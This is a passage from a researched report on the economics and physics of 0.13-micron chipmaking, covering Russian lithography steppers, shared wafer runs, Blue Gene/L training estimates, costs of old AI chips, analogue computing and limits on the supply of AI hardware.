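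Buying the right machines does not guarantee this improvement. AMD added polishing and trench isolation to its 0.35-micron process and then had great trouble getting it into production. As a result, AMD missed its production and profit targets for several quarters, according to Microprocessor Report's 1998 editorial *IC Manufacturing Complexity Increases*. TSMC had a much easier time with copper. It started a crash programme after IBM announced copper wires and had them working in its 0.25-micron process within a year. Chiang had expected problems in volume production and was astonished when none appeared. He credited the companies that sold TSMC the copper machines.

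Toolmakers therefore hold some of the know-how, and a customer gets it along with the machine. Anyone who also has to build the machines doesn't get that help. If a line prints badly, the fault may be in the lens, the laser, the resist or the recipe, and there is no earlier customer who can help find it.

Each chip design also needs its own set of masks, which costs the same however many chips the customer orders. In the early 2000s, a 0.13-micron set commonly cost between half a million and a million dollars. Coarser masks are much cheaper. vpk.name's *Российский 350-нм фотолитограф оценили в 500 млн рублей* gives a recent Russian price of 12 million roubles for 24 masks for a 350 nm machine. That is about $150,000, or $6,000 a mask, at roughly 81 roubles to the dollar, the rate implied by Tom's Hardware's conversions.

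### Russia starts late

Russia already makes 0.13-micron-class chips, but on foreign machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Russian chipmakers have developed two processes for them, both of which rely on ASML equipment. heise online's *Chip production* cites Dutch reports that Russian firms also imported obsolete ASML systems from China. In CNews' *Создан опытный образец самого передового в России литографа для производства чипов* (2026), Konstantin Lapotko, a project manager at the holding company SNDGLOBAL, estimates that Russia has 25 to 40 comparable foreign machines. He expects it to need 15 to 25 more by 2030–2032 because of wear and new production lines.

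The Russian state commissioned replacements in 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), a company near Moscow, won contracts for two steppers, one for 350 nm chips and one for 130 nm. A stepper is a lithography machine that exposes one small rectangle of the wafer, moves the wafer along and exposes the next. Planar, a Belarusian company with experience in such equipment, works on both.

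The 350 nm machine came first. It uses 1990s technology except for a solid-state laser in place of the usual mercury lamp. According to TrendForce, Anatoly Kovalev, who runs ZNTC, said that testing had ended in December 2024. The company was selling the machine by April 2026, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026). The basic version costs 392 million roubles, about $4.8 million, and the customer pays half in advance and waits 18 months. Alexander Timoshenko, who heads a Russian technology company, told CNews that the price was far too high by world standards for what the machine could do, but probably necessary for learning to build one. Others in the industry thought it comparable to foreign prices or well below them.

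It is unclear whether any customer has received one. In August 2026 CNews wrote that ZNTC had already handed a machine to a company in Element, a Russian chipmaking group. In September CNews's sources said that the first production machine would go to Mapper in December and the second to the Element company. Mapper makes sensors, so a successful delivery there would not show how well the machine makes logic chips.

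The 130 nm stepper is at an earlier stage. On 28 September 2026 Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, announced in a speech that Russia and Belarus had jointly made a prototype for mass-producing a wide range of chips (Life.ru, *Россия и Белоруссия создали первый литограф на 130 нанометров*, 2026). But the work the ministry had accepted on 7 August consisted of two prototype 193 nm lasers, masks, test structures, a bench for measuring lenses and some basic process steps. Kovalev told CNews at the time that the stepper was only a prototype, and that preliminary tests and a basic manufacturing process still lay ahead.

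In November 2026 the ministry demanded a fine of 138.97 million roubles, about $1.7 million, from ZNTC for missing the 31 March deadline for that stage, according to CNews' *Производитель первого российского литографа оштрафован на сотню миллионов за срыв сроков* (2026). The project was meant to free Russia from foreign machines, but Kovalev blamed the delay on foreign suppliers, who had become restrictive after the European Union put ZNTC under sanctions.

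Kovalev says the whole project will still meet its contract deadline of 31 December 2026 and that series deliveries will start in 2027. Tom's Hardware thinks commercial wafers are unlikely before about 2029. The later date looks more realistic because ZNTC has yet to show that the machine can print and align patterns accurately for months, and each customer must then fit it into a production line and show the same accuracy there.

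The ministry allocated 5.7 billion roubles, or about $70 million, for the whole development, which is small by industry standards. The stage that ended in August cost 2.46 billion, including 913 million for materials and components and only 95 million for wages. CNews values the stepper alone at 542 million roubles. If ZNTC sold 20 of them, the middle of Lapotko's range, development would add another 285 million to the cost of each. A market that small gives private investors little reason to pay for the next model.

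China has had longer and has a much larger industry to sell to. *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (ixbt.com, 2026) reports claims by Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, that Chinese logic and memory plants already use its machines and that the machines have processed more than 10 million wafers in total. The newest models include one that uses 248 nm light, the wavelength Intel used to print its 0.13-micron chips. SMEE also says its machines are approaching those of foreign rivals in alignment and speed. If the company's own claims are right, a latecomer can reach this level in about two decades.

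A working stepper would still leave Russia short of other equipment. The Insider's *Businessman with interests in Germany bypassed sanctions by exporting U.S. lithography machines* traces American plasma etching machines (which the headline wrongly calls lithography machines) that reached Russian chipmakers through a Hong Kong company despite US bans. Russia's plans are also far more advanced than its existing hardware. Lee and Kuo's *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development* describes the Russian Academy of Sciences' ten-year roadmap for an EUV machine with an 11.2 nm wavelength. The rest of the industry uses 13.5 nm, so Russia would need its own mirrors and light source.

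### Ordering chips instead

Most people who want a 0.13-micron chip can order one. This became much easier around 2000. Before then, Diefendorff explains, the big Taiwanese foundries were more than a generation behind the leading chipmakers, so a small company with a fast design had to partner with a large chipmaker or pay IBM's notoriously high prices. Once the foundries had nearly caught up, they also offered libraries of ready-made circuit blocks, which let small teams design chips that had previously taken a hundred people.

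The foundry gives its customers a process design kit, which contains the design rules, mathematical models of how the transistors behave, and usually a library of finished logic gates. The designer describes a circuit, and software arranges the gates, draws the wires, simulates the result and checks it against the rules. The software then produces a file of shapes, one set per layer, which a mask shop uses to make the masks. Foundries normally release a kit only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and the usual design software is expensive.

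Open kits remove both obstacles. In 2020 SkyWater and Google published SKY130, a kit for SkyWater's process in Minnesota. Anyone can download it and use it with free software. IHP, a publicly funded research institute in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany, later published a kit for its SG13G2 process, which adds very fast silicon-germanium transistors for radio and radar circuits. Both processes are called 130 nm, but neither is equivalent to Intel's. SKY130's shortest standard gates are 150 nm long, compared with 60 nm for Intel's, and its wires are aluminium.

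Shared wafer runs split the cost of the masks among many customers. The Russian 350 nm stepper exposes a field of 22 by 22 mm, so one set of masks has room for about 48 designs of ten square millimetres each. If the set costs $500,000, each customer's share is about $10,400. A 200 mm wafer holds about 45 whole fields, and so about 45 copies of every design, so two or three wafers are enough to give each customer 100 chips. But customers have to wait for the next scheduled run.

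Efabless, a Californian company, built its business on SKY130. Google paid it to run several free rounds for designers who published their work, and it sold places on other runs under the name chipIgnite. It closed in March 2025 after failing to raise more money, and some customers who had paid for designs already in production had nobody to deliver them. SkyWater's fab was still working and the kit was still free to download, but customers had lost the firm that gathered the designs, booked the wafers and arranged the packaging. A new company, ChipFoundry, revived chipIgnite later that year. Tiny Tapeout, a service that divides one place among hundreds of hobbyists and students, had depended on Efabless and spread its later runs between IHP and SkyWater.

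The SKY130 and SG13G2 prices below are approximate and date from 2025. The last row is Reyes's estimate, from *A Cutting-Edge Chip Fab Costs $28 Billion*, for a process several generations finer.

| Route | Price | What the customer gets | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| chipIgnite, on SKY130 | about $15,000 | ten square millimetres, 100 packaged chips | about half a year |
| IHP shared run, on SG13G2 | several thousand euros per square millimetre, free for some open designs | a few dozen unpackaged chips | several months |
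| Tiny Tapeout, on either | up to a few hundred dollars | room for about 1,000 logic gates, one chip on a test board | half a year or more |
| TSMC shared run, 28 nm (Reyes) | $30,000–50,000 | prototypes | 12–16 weeks |

At $150 a chip, the first of these routes is suited to testing whether a design works. A customer who wants thousands of chips has to order whole wafers and usually pay for a full set of masks, but the price per chip then falls steeply. Prototypes at 28 nm cost only two or three times as much as the SKY130 service, and their transistors are many times denser. For a customer whom the foundries will accept, the main reasons to choose a 0.13-micron process are therefore its open design kit and low price, rather than its age alone.

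The customer owns little besides the design. Another company schedules the runs and decides whether to keep the process going. A layout drawn to one foundry's rules will not work at another's, so a designer who loses access has to redo much of the work with a new design kit. Governments can also cut off access. MCST, the Russian firm behind the Elbrus processors, relied on TSMC until Taiwan restricted chip supplies after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. MCST still had its engineers and designs, but Russia had no comparable fab to make the chips. The company now hopes Russian fabs will be able to make 28 nm chips between 2028 and 2030, according to 3DTested's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030*.

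### Very small fabs

Sam Zeloof made chips himself, without a foundry. As a teenager he set up a lab in his parents' garage in New Jersey, largely with second-hand equipment. His 2021 chips had 100 transistors each, with gates 10 microns long, as in the technology of the early 1970s. Those gates are 77 times longer than 0.13-micron gates, which implies that each transistor has roughly 6,000 times the area. He also had help from a commercial fab, which had already grown the gate oxide and laid down the polysilicon on the surplus wafers he started from.

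Reyes credits Zeloof with features of 300 nm. That may be true of a single printed line, but it does not describe his working transistors, because printing a thin line is much easier than aligning several layers of them. (Reyes also has Intel introducing 300 nm technology in 2001, the year in which Intel was moving to 0.13 micron.)

AIST, a national research institute in Japan, developed Minimal Fab, a system that makes chips on wafers 12.5 mm across, about the size of a fingernail. Each wafer often carries a single chip. Each step has its own cabinet, 30 cm wide, and the wafer travels between cabinets in a sealed capsule, so only the inside of the machines has to be clean. The developers aimed for a complete line at about 500 million yen, or a few million dollars. The lithography machine needs no masks and prints features of about half a micron, nearly four times as coarse as 0.13 micron.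 Research groups have made working transistors and simple circuits on it. A 200 mm wafer has 256 times the area, so Minimal Fab suits people who want very few chips of each design.

Zeloof has since gone into business with Jim Keller, who designed well-known processors at AMD and Apple. Their company, Fab2 (formerly Atomic Semi), raised $15 million in 2023 in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund. It intends to mass-produce small fabs, including their pumps and valves, and by July 2026 it had about 84 employees. It has published no prices, yields or process specifications. Reyes guesses that each fab might cost $2–5 million, reach 180 nm and turn a design into a chip in two or three days. These guesses deserve little weight. For instance, Reyes suggests that the $15 million would pay for the headquarters, staff and equipment, but 84 people at the article's own figure of $200,000 a year would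 use it up in less than eleven months.

Fab2 plans to draw its patterns with a beam of electrons, which needs no masks and can produce lines well below 0.13 micron. The difficulty is speed. Resist needs a certain electric charge per unit of area, so the writing time is

time = dose × area ÷ beam current

At an illustrative dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a 10-nanoampere electron beam takes 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, to write one layer of a one-square-centimetre chip if the pattern covers a quarter of the surface. One layer of a full 200 mm wafer takes nine days, while a stepper does the same job in under two minutes. Writing 25 layers would take about 17 hours for a single chip, which is acceptable for a prototype, but about seven and a half months for a full wafer. A stronger beam is faster, but its electrons repel one another and blur the pattern.

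## What AI could run on 0.13-micron chips

A 0.13-micron chip can carry out any calculation that a newer chip can, but it uses more electricity for each step and needs more silicon to reach the same speed. For AI, these penalties range from tolerable to prohibitive, depending mostly on whether the chip is training a model or running one, and on whether it was designed for that job.

### Why smaller transistors use less energy

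A logic gate sends a signal by charging or discharging the wires and transistors connected to its output. The energy this takes is roughly

energy per switch = C × V²

where C is the capacitance of those wires and transistors and V is the supply voltage. If every dimension on the chip shrinks by a factor S, the capacitance falls by S. Until the early 2000s designers could cut the voltage by about S as well, so the energy fell by S³. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out this recipe in 1974. It also kept chips cool. The smaller chip has S² as many transistors per square centimetre, each switching S times as often, and S² × S ÷ S³ = 1, so the heat per square centimetre stays the same.

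Supply voltage more or less stopped falling around the 90 nm node. A transistor that runs on a lower voltage must also turn on at a lower voltage, and lowering that threshold by a tenth of a volt lets roughly ten times as much current leak through when the transistor is off. Below a supply voltage of about one volt, the leakage wastes more power than the lower voltage saves.

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compared eight processes to find the cheapest for custom data-centre chips. The table below shows energy and silicon cost relative to 0.13 micron. Silicon cost is the price of enough silicon to reach a given speed.

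| Process | Supply voltage | Energy per operation | Silicon cost | Set of masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 2.5 V | 8.4 | 3.9 | $65,000 |
| 180 nm | 1.8 V | 3.1 | 1.6 | $105,000 |
| 0.13 micron | 1.2 V | 1 | 1 | $290,000 |
| 90 nm | 1.0 V | 0.48 | 0.36 | $560,000 |
| 65 nm | 1.0 V | 0.35 | 0.27 | $700,000 |
| 40 nm | 0.9 V | 0.17 | 0.20 | $1.25 million |
| 28 nm | 0.9 V | 0.12 | 0.22 | $2.25 million |
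| 16 nm | 0.8 V | 0.055 | 0.14 | $5.7 million |

An operation at 16 nm takes about an eighteenth of the energy it takes at 0.13 micron. This estimate multiplies a factor of 8.1 for the lower capacitance by (1.2 ÷ 0.8)² for the lower voltage. It treats the node names as real lengths, but the parts have shrunk less than the names imply, so the factor of 18 may overstate the saving. Dennard scaling would have reduced the energy by a factor of (130 ÷ 16)³, or more than 500, but the supply voltage would have had to drop to 0.15 V.

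The cost of silicon improved even less, because wafers became more expensive. By these figures, a given speed cost slightly more at 28 nm than at 40 nm.

AI hardware has kept improving anyway. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance per watt of AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because chips became more efficient. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every two and a half years, but the gains come from better chip designs as well as smaller transistors.

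### Blue Gene/L

IBM's Blue Gene/L is a good test case because it was the largest computer built from 0.13-micron processors. It simulated nuclear weapons at a laboratory in California and led the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers from November 2004 until 2008.

Each BlueGene/L compute chip had two processors running at 700 MHz. Each processor could do four floating-point operations per clock cycle, so a chip peaked at 0.7 billion × 4 × 2 = 5.6 billion FLOP/s. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Expanded BlueGene/L supercomputer sets new mark* (2007), IBM and the laboratory enlarged the machine that year from 65,536 compute chips to 106,496, which gave it a peak of 596 trillion FLOP/s. It reached 478 trillion, or 80 per cent of the peak, on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a huge set of equations. TOP500's *November 2007* (2007) lists its power consumption as 2,329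 kilowatts.

TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title* lists Blue Gene/L's memory before the expansion as 32 tebibytes, or half a gibibyte per chip. The laboratory added 40,960 chips with one gibibyte each, bringing the total to 72 tebibytes, or about 79 trillion bytes.

The energy figures can be checked against the same list. IBM made the chips for Blue Gene/L's successor, Blue Gene/P, at 90 nm, and the Blue Gene/P in Jülich, Germany, did about 1.6 times as much LINPACK work per joule as Blue Gene/L. The table of processes implies a factor of 2.1. Some shortfall is to be expected, because a supercomputer also uses power for memory, networking and power supplies, which a new logic process does not improve as much.

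### Training on Blue Gene/L

Training a neural network seldom uses a large machine's full capacity. At 30 per cent of its peak, Blue Gene/L would sustain about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. OpenAI published the amount of computation used to train GPT-3, but the other amounts below are outside estimates.

| Model | Arithmetic to train it | Time on Blue Gene/L |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012), recognises objects in photographs | 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 47 minutes |
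| GPT-2 (2019), writes fluent but unreliable text | 2 × 10^21 FLOP | 4 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 55 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,500 years |

Blue Gene/L would have taken less than an hour to train AlexNet, the network that started the current boom in neural networks. The chips for that breakthrough therefore existed in 2007, before the large collection of labelled photographs and the program itself. Price also mattered, since few researchers could use a weapons laboratory's supercomputer, whereas AlexNet's developers trained it on two gaming GPUs in under a week.

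Training GPT-4 would take 1,300 years even at the LINPACK speed, so the choice of 30 per cent hardly affects the conclusion. At 30 per cent, training would use about 72 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly as much as Austria uses in a year.

Finishing in three months would take about 14,000 Blue Gene/Ls, which would draw 33 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts xAI's Colossus, the fastest AI supercomputer in March 2025, at about 300 megawatts, so the old machines would need 110 times as much power. They would contain 1.5 billion compute chips of about 1.2 square centimetres each. TSMC planned to process 602,000 wafers at its Fab 6 plant in 2001. At that rate, the plant would need nearly ten years to make the chips, even if every chip worked and none of the wafer went to waste. The machines would also have to exchange updates to the model continually, which these calculations leave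 out.

### Running a model on Blue Gene/L

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token takes about two operations per parameter, one of the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 30 per cent of its peak speed, Blue Gene/L could produce about 1,300 tokens a second, shared among all its users.

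The model would fit easily in the machine's memory. Its 70 billion parameters take up 280 billion bytes when stored as 32-bit numbers, and the whole machine could hold more than 280 copies. But no single chip has more than one gibibyte of memory, so each copy must be spread over hundreds of chips. A model of this size typically has about 80 layers, and the chips would have to exchange partial results at every layer to produce each token.

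A thousand of these chips could hold one copy of the model with memory left over. They would draw about 22 kilowatts and, if the network were fast enough, generate about 12 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. In principle, a 0.13-micron machine the size of a large cupboard could therefore run the model fast enough for conversation, though it could never have trained it.

Blue Gene/L would use a lot of electricity for each answer. Dividing its 2,329 kilowatts by 1,300 tokens a second gives about 1,800 joules per token, so a 500-token answer would use a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. Price and performance figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, imply that one Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, nearly twice the peak of the whole of Blue Gene/L. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,000 with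 its share of the rest of the server. Counting the server, and at the same 30 per cent of peak, it uses about 0.5 joules per token, nearly 4,000 times less than Blue Gene/L.

Neither figure is a measurement. An accelerator gets near 0.5 joules only when it serves many users at once, because it then reads the model from memory once for the whole group instead of once per user.

The comparison also understates what the 0.13-micron process could do for AI, because IBM designed Blue Gene/L for physics. Its chips did arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which have 53 significant binary digits, while the 16-bit numbers common in AI have 11 or fewer. A multiplier circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of digits. A 64-bit multiplier is therefore about (53 ÷ 11)², or 23, times as large as one for 16-bit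 numbers with 11 significant digits.

Better transistors account for an estimated factor of about 55 in the gap. The table of processes gives a factor of 18 from 0.13 micron to 16 nm, and *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, gives a further factor of 3 from 16 nm to the 5 nm generation that the H100 belongs to. The remaining factor of 70 comes from the narrower numbers and from a design that uses a larger share of its energy for arithmetic. A new 0.13-micron chip could achieve much of that factor of 70.

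### What old chips cost to use

*AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) is the best-known attempt to price AI chips by generation. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. Its estimates are historical and use 2020 prices.

The model starts from a hypothetical 5 nm GPU of 610 square millimetres, based on Nvidia's P100, and estimates what the same number of transistors would cost on older processes. At 90 nm they would cover about one and a half 300 mm wafers, so the "chip" would be a large group of chips. The model adds the costs of design, spread over five million chips, and of packaging and testing to the foundry's price. eeNews Europe's *5nm wafer costs double says AI chip report* puts the total for 5 nm at $426, made up of $238 for the foundry, $108 for design and $80 for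 packaging and testing.

| Process | Cost to produce | Electricity per year | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | $3,877 | $9,667 | $32,878 |
| 65 nm | $2,298 | $7,733 | $25,497 |
| 40 nm | $1,152 | $3,867 | $12,753 |
| 28 nm | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 |
| 16/12 nm | $577 | $622 | $2,443 |
| 7 nm | $421 | $242 | $1,147 |
| 5 nm | $426 | $194 | $1,008 |

The oldest chip costs 33 times as much as the newest over three years, and most of the difference is electricity. Khan (2020) summarized the comparison in a short companion paper, *Why AI Chips Matter*, claiming that chips at 16 nm or finer are at least ten times as cost-effective as old ones. CSET concluded that it was virtually impossible to develop and deploy leading AI without the newest chips. However, the model measures only cost-effectiveness, and a government that badly wants a capability may pay ten times the going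 rate for it.

The wafer prices are the weakest part of Khan and Mann's estimates. They fitted a curve to TSMC's spending on its fabs, then assumed that a quarter of the investment depreciates each year and that this depreciation always makes up a quarter of the wafer's price. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*, a TechSpot article, reproduces the calculation for 5 nm, in which $16,746 of investment per wafer of yearly capacity gives $4,235 of depreciation and a price of $16,988. TechPowerUp's *Alleged Prices of TSMC Silicon Wafers Appear* (2020) printed the same 10 nm and 5 nm prices as if they had leaked from TSMC.

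Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, objected that TSMC writes off its machines over five years and its buildings over ten, so a 90 nm line was fully written off by 2020. He thought the model's price was too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though by less than a factor of ten. Jones sells a rival cost model, but his point about depreciation is easy to check against TSMC's stated policy. His corrections would make the old chips look worse, since they raise the price at 90 nm and lower it at 5 nm, but they would not change how much electricity the chips use.

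The model stops one generation short of 0.13 micron. Applying Khazraee and colleagues' factor of 2.1 for the missing generation raises the electricity cost to about $20,000 a year, about 100 times the cost at 5 nm. The other two studies give a factor of 55. The estimates agree to within a factor of two, which is about as close as one can expect when each extrapolates across twenty years of manufacturing.

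### How much a better design can recover

For some jobs, a specialized chip made on an old process can beat a general-purpose chip made on a newer one. Khazraee and colleagues designed a circuit for mining Bitcoin, which repeats one fixed calculation, a hash, as often as possible. They laid it out for 28 nm and worked out how it would perform on other processes. At 0.13 micron it would use 4.35 watts per billion hashes a second, compared with 419 for AMD's 7970, a 28 nm graphics card. The custom chip would therefore do nearly 100 times as much work per joule, despite being at least three generations behind. Counting the cost of hardware, power and building, it would be 69 times as cheap to run.

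The advantage shrinks when the job depends on memory. For Litecoin, a currency designed to require a lot of memory for mining in order to discourage custom chips, the 0.13-micron design was only about six times as cheap as the graphics card. Neural networks also need a lot of memory. Khazraee and colleagues modeled a neural-network chip only at 40 nm and finer, because they ruled out older processes by requiring a clock of about 607 MHz to give users quick answers. The GPU they compared it with dates from 2012 and has no circuits designed for neural networks. Current accelerators do, so a custom chip has a much smaller advantage over them.

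*Defying Moore* asks a closely related question about newer chips: can a 12 nm design match GPUs made at 7 and 5 nm? Its first step is to estimate what smaller transistors are worth. The study divides the time a chip spends on a neural network into three parts, according to whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth (how fast data arrive from memory) or delay holds it up. It then applies this formula:

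speedup = 1 ÷ (r_arithmetic ÷ s_arithmetic + r_memory ÷ s_memory + r_delay ÷ s_delay)

Each r is the share of time spent on one part of the work, and each s is how much faster that part becomes. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm gives 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits in the same area, each about 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5 times. Memory bandwidth does not improve, because a 12 nm chip can use the same memory as a 3 nm one. The study concludes that the newer process makes language models at most 2.9 times as fast.

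That result depends heavily on the shares of time spent on arithmetic and memory. In the study, BERT, a small language model from 2018, spent 72 per cent of its time on arithmetic and 25 per cent on memory when run on Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip, which gives a speedup of about 3.2. For speech recognition, the shares were 80 and 15 per cent, which gives about 4.5. Training a very large model in big batches spends even more of its time on arithmetic, so the newer process would give a larger speedup there than the headline figure suggests.

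The second step is a chip called Galileo. It leaves out hardware that GPUs carry for other work, such as 64-bit arithmetic, and its small cores pass data directly to one another instead of repeatedly fetching it from memory. Nobody has manufactured Galileo, so in the study it was simulated on a standard set of AI tasks and the results were compared with Nvidia's published ones.

| | 12 nm Galileo against the 7 nm A100 | 12 nm Galileo against the 5 nm H100 |
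|---|---|---|
| Speed, running models | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Speed, training | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Work per joule, running models | 7 times | 3.8 times |
| Work per joule, training | 6 times | 3.0 times |
| Chip area | 498 against 840 mm² | 830 against 840 mm² |

On the old process, a Galileo with as much arithmetic capacity as the H100 would be too large for a lithography machine to print in one exposure, so the study compared the H100 with a version that had about three-quarters as much. This smaller version trained BERT more slowly than the H100. The study attributes the gap to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit numbers, which a future Galileo could adopt.

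Simulated chips tend to do better than real ones, and all the tests used a single chip and models far smaller than GPT-3. Nvidia could also adopt the same ideas at 5 nm, and then the 12 nm design would fall behind again. Still, the study makes a good case that a country restricted to 12 nm could have useful AI chips, which matters for Chinese accelerators. It is much less informative about 0.13 micron, because its argument relies on 12 nm chips having the same fast memory as the newest ones.

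### A 0.13-micron machine designed for AI

These figures allow a rough estimate for a hypothetical machine built from new 0.13-micron chips that copy as much of the H100's design as possible. The 5 nm node is about 54 times as dense as Intel's 0.13-micron process. If the 0.13-micron chips ran at 700 MHz, like Blue Gene/L's, they would have half the clock speed that *Defying Moore* gives for the H100. Matching one H100 would then take about 108 times as much silicon area, or about three whole 200 mm wafers.

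Training GPT-4 in three months takes about 8,500 H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak. Matching them with 0.13-micron chips would take about 25,000 wafers, which Fab 6 could have processed in about two weeks if every chip worked. If the older chips used 55 to 100 times as much energy for the same work, the machine would draw between 470 and 880 megawatts. The lower figure is about one and a half times the power draw of Colossus.

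The estimate's biggest omission is memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, stacked beside the processor. Around 2001 a memory chip typically held 32 megabytes or less, so matching one H100 would take at least 2,500 chips, spread over many circuit boards. Sending signals between them takes energy and time, and the processors would often have to wait for data. The builders could buy modern memory instead, but that also comes from advanced fabs. The real machine would be larger and use more power than estimated, perhaps by a lot.

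Even so, this is very different from 14,000 Blue Gene/Ls. The 0.13-micron process alone does not put a model like GPT-4 out of reach of an organisation with a large fab, a power station and a good chip design, but it makes the attempt so wasteful that nobody who can buy newer chips would consider it.

### Comparing the machine with a brain

Contributors to the Extropians list gave estimates of the brain's computing speed that differed by a factor of ten thousand. The most careful later estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

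One of Carlsmith's methods starts with the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, every second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce what each signal does, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. After comparing this with other methods, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

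Blue Gene/L's peak of 6 × 10^14 falls inside the first range. It is 60 times the bottom of that range, a little over half of Carlsmith's 10^15, and less than a hundredth of the top. So a 0.13-micron machine may have had enough raw speed, or it may have been short by a factor of a million. Blue Gene/L also drew more than 100,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

Carlsmith's figure assumes that somebody has the right software, which he noted might be very hard to create. It covers the computation needed to run a working mind but not to produce one, and the neural networks above took far more computation to train than to run.

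### A language model on a 2005 laptop

The programmer Andrew Rossignol reported in 2025 that he had run a language model on a PowerBook G4, a 2005 Apple laptop with one gigabyte of memory and a 1.5 GHz processor made on a 0.13-micron process. He adapted a short, freely available program to the laptop and loaded a model with 110 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories.

The laptop generated 0.77 tokens a second. When Rossignol rewrote the central calculation to use the processor's vector unit, which works on four numbers at once, the speed rose only to 0.88. The gain was small because the processor has to read the whole model from memory for every token, and the model takes up 440 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The laptop's memory connection could carry at most about 1.3 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about three tokens a second however fast the arithmetic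 is.

The report is credible, and anyone with such a laptop can repeat the experiment. The model it ran slowly generates stories for small children. It has about one six-hundredth as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter model, and it cannot answer questions or follow instructions.

### Analogue and optical chips

Since fetching numbers from memory costs so much, some researchers do the arithmetic inside the memory itself. In an analogue chip of this kind, each memory cell stores a parameter as a conductance, which measures how easily current passes through it. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from all the cells on one wire add up:

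I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + ...

This sum of products is the basic operation of a neural network. The wire computes it in one step without moving the parameters. The cells don't have to be tiny, so the method suits old manufacturing processes.

Weier Wan and colleagues (2022) built the NeuRRAM chip on a 0.13-micron process with about three million cells. It correctly identified 99 per cent of handwritten digits, 85.7 per cent of small photographs in ten categories, and 84.7 per cent of short spoken commands. A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had earlier adapted 180 nm flash memory to read digits. Its chip took less than a microsecond and 20 billionths of a joule per digit, but got only about 95 per cent right.

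These are tiny networks by current standards. A parameter that can be negative commonly takes two cells, and at that rate a 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 46,000 NeuRRAM chips. Analogue currents are noisy, and the errors build up from layer to layer. The chip also has to convert its results to digital form between layers, which uses up part of the energy it saved. Rewriting the cells is slow and wears them out, so chips like these are much better at running a fixed model than at training one.

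Optical chips do similar sums with light. The beams travel through silicon channels several hundred nanometres wide, which an old fab can print, and strengthen or cancel one another where they meet. Yichen Shen and colleagues (2017) used a chip with 56 adjustable junctions to distinguish four vowel sounds. It was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for an ordinary computer running the same network. They still needed a computer to simulate the steps between layers. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported an optical processor that could run BERT and standard image-recognition networks with nearly the accuracy of a digital chip. Its optical parts did the multiplications, while modern digital chips in the same package stored the data and controlled the light.

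## Why fabrication limits the supply of AI hardware

In 2026 even the richest AI developers could not buy as many modern accelerators as they wanted. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute, concluded in May that chip production had become the tightest limit on how fast they could add computing power. They had the money to buy more. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion between them that year, most of it on AI infrastructure.

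### From design to finished accelerator

Chip design is the stage with the most competition, because a designer needs no factory. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by the end of 2025, and that Nvidia's supplied over 66 per cent of the computing power in use. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* estimates that designing a leading chip takes a year or more. Google introduced the second version of its TPU, an accelerator for its own data centres, 27 months after the first, and the next two versions at 15-month intervals. Switching foundries means redoing much of the design work, so a company that can't get enough wafers from TSMC can't quickly turn to Samsung.

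Printing a chip's finest layers requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. A rival to ASML would have to develop its own light source and mirrors, then find a chipmaker willing to risk a production line on an unproven machine. TSMC said in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion, because it plans capacity with its toolmakers well in advance. A new chipmaker would probably have to wait behind TSMC for machines.

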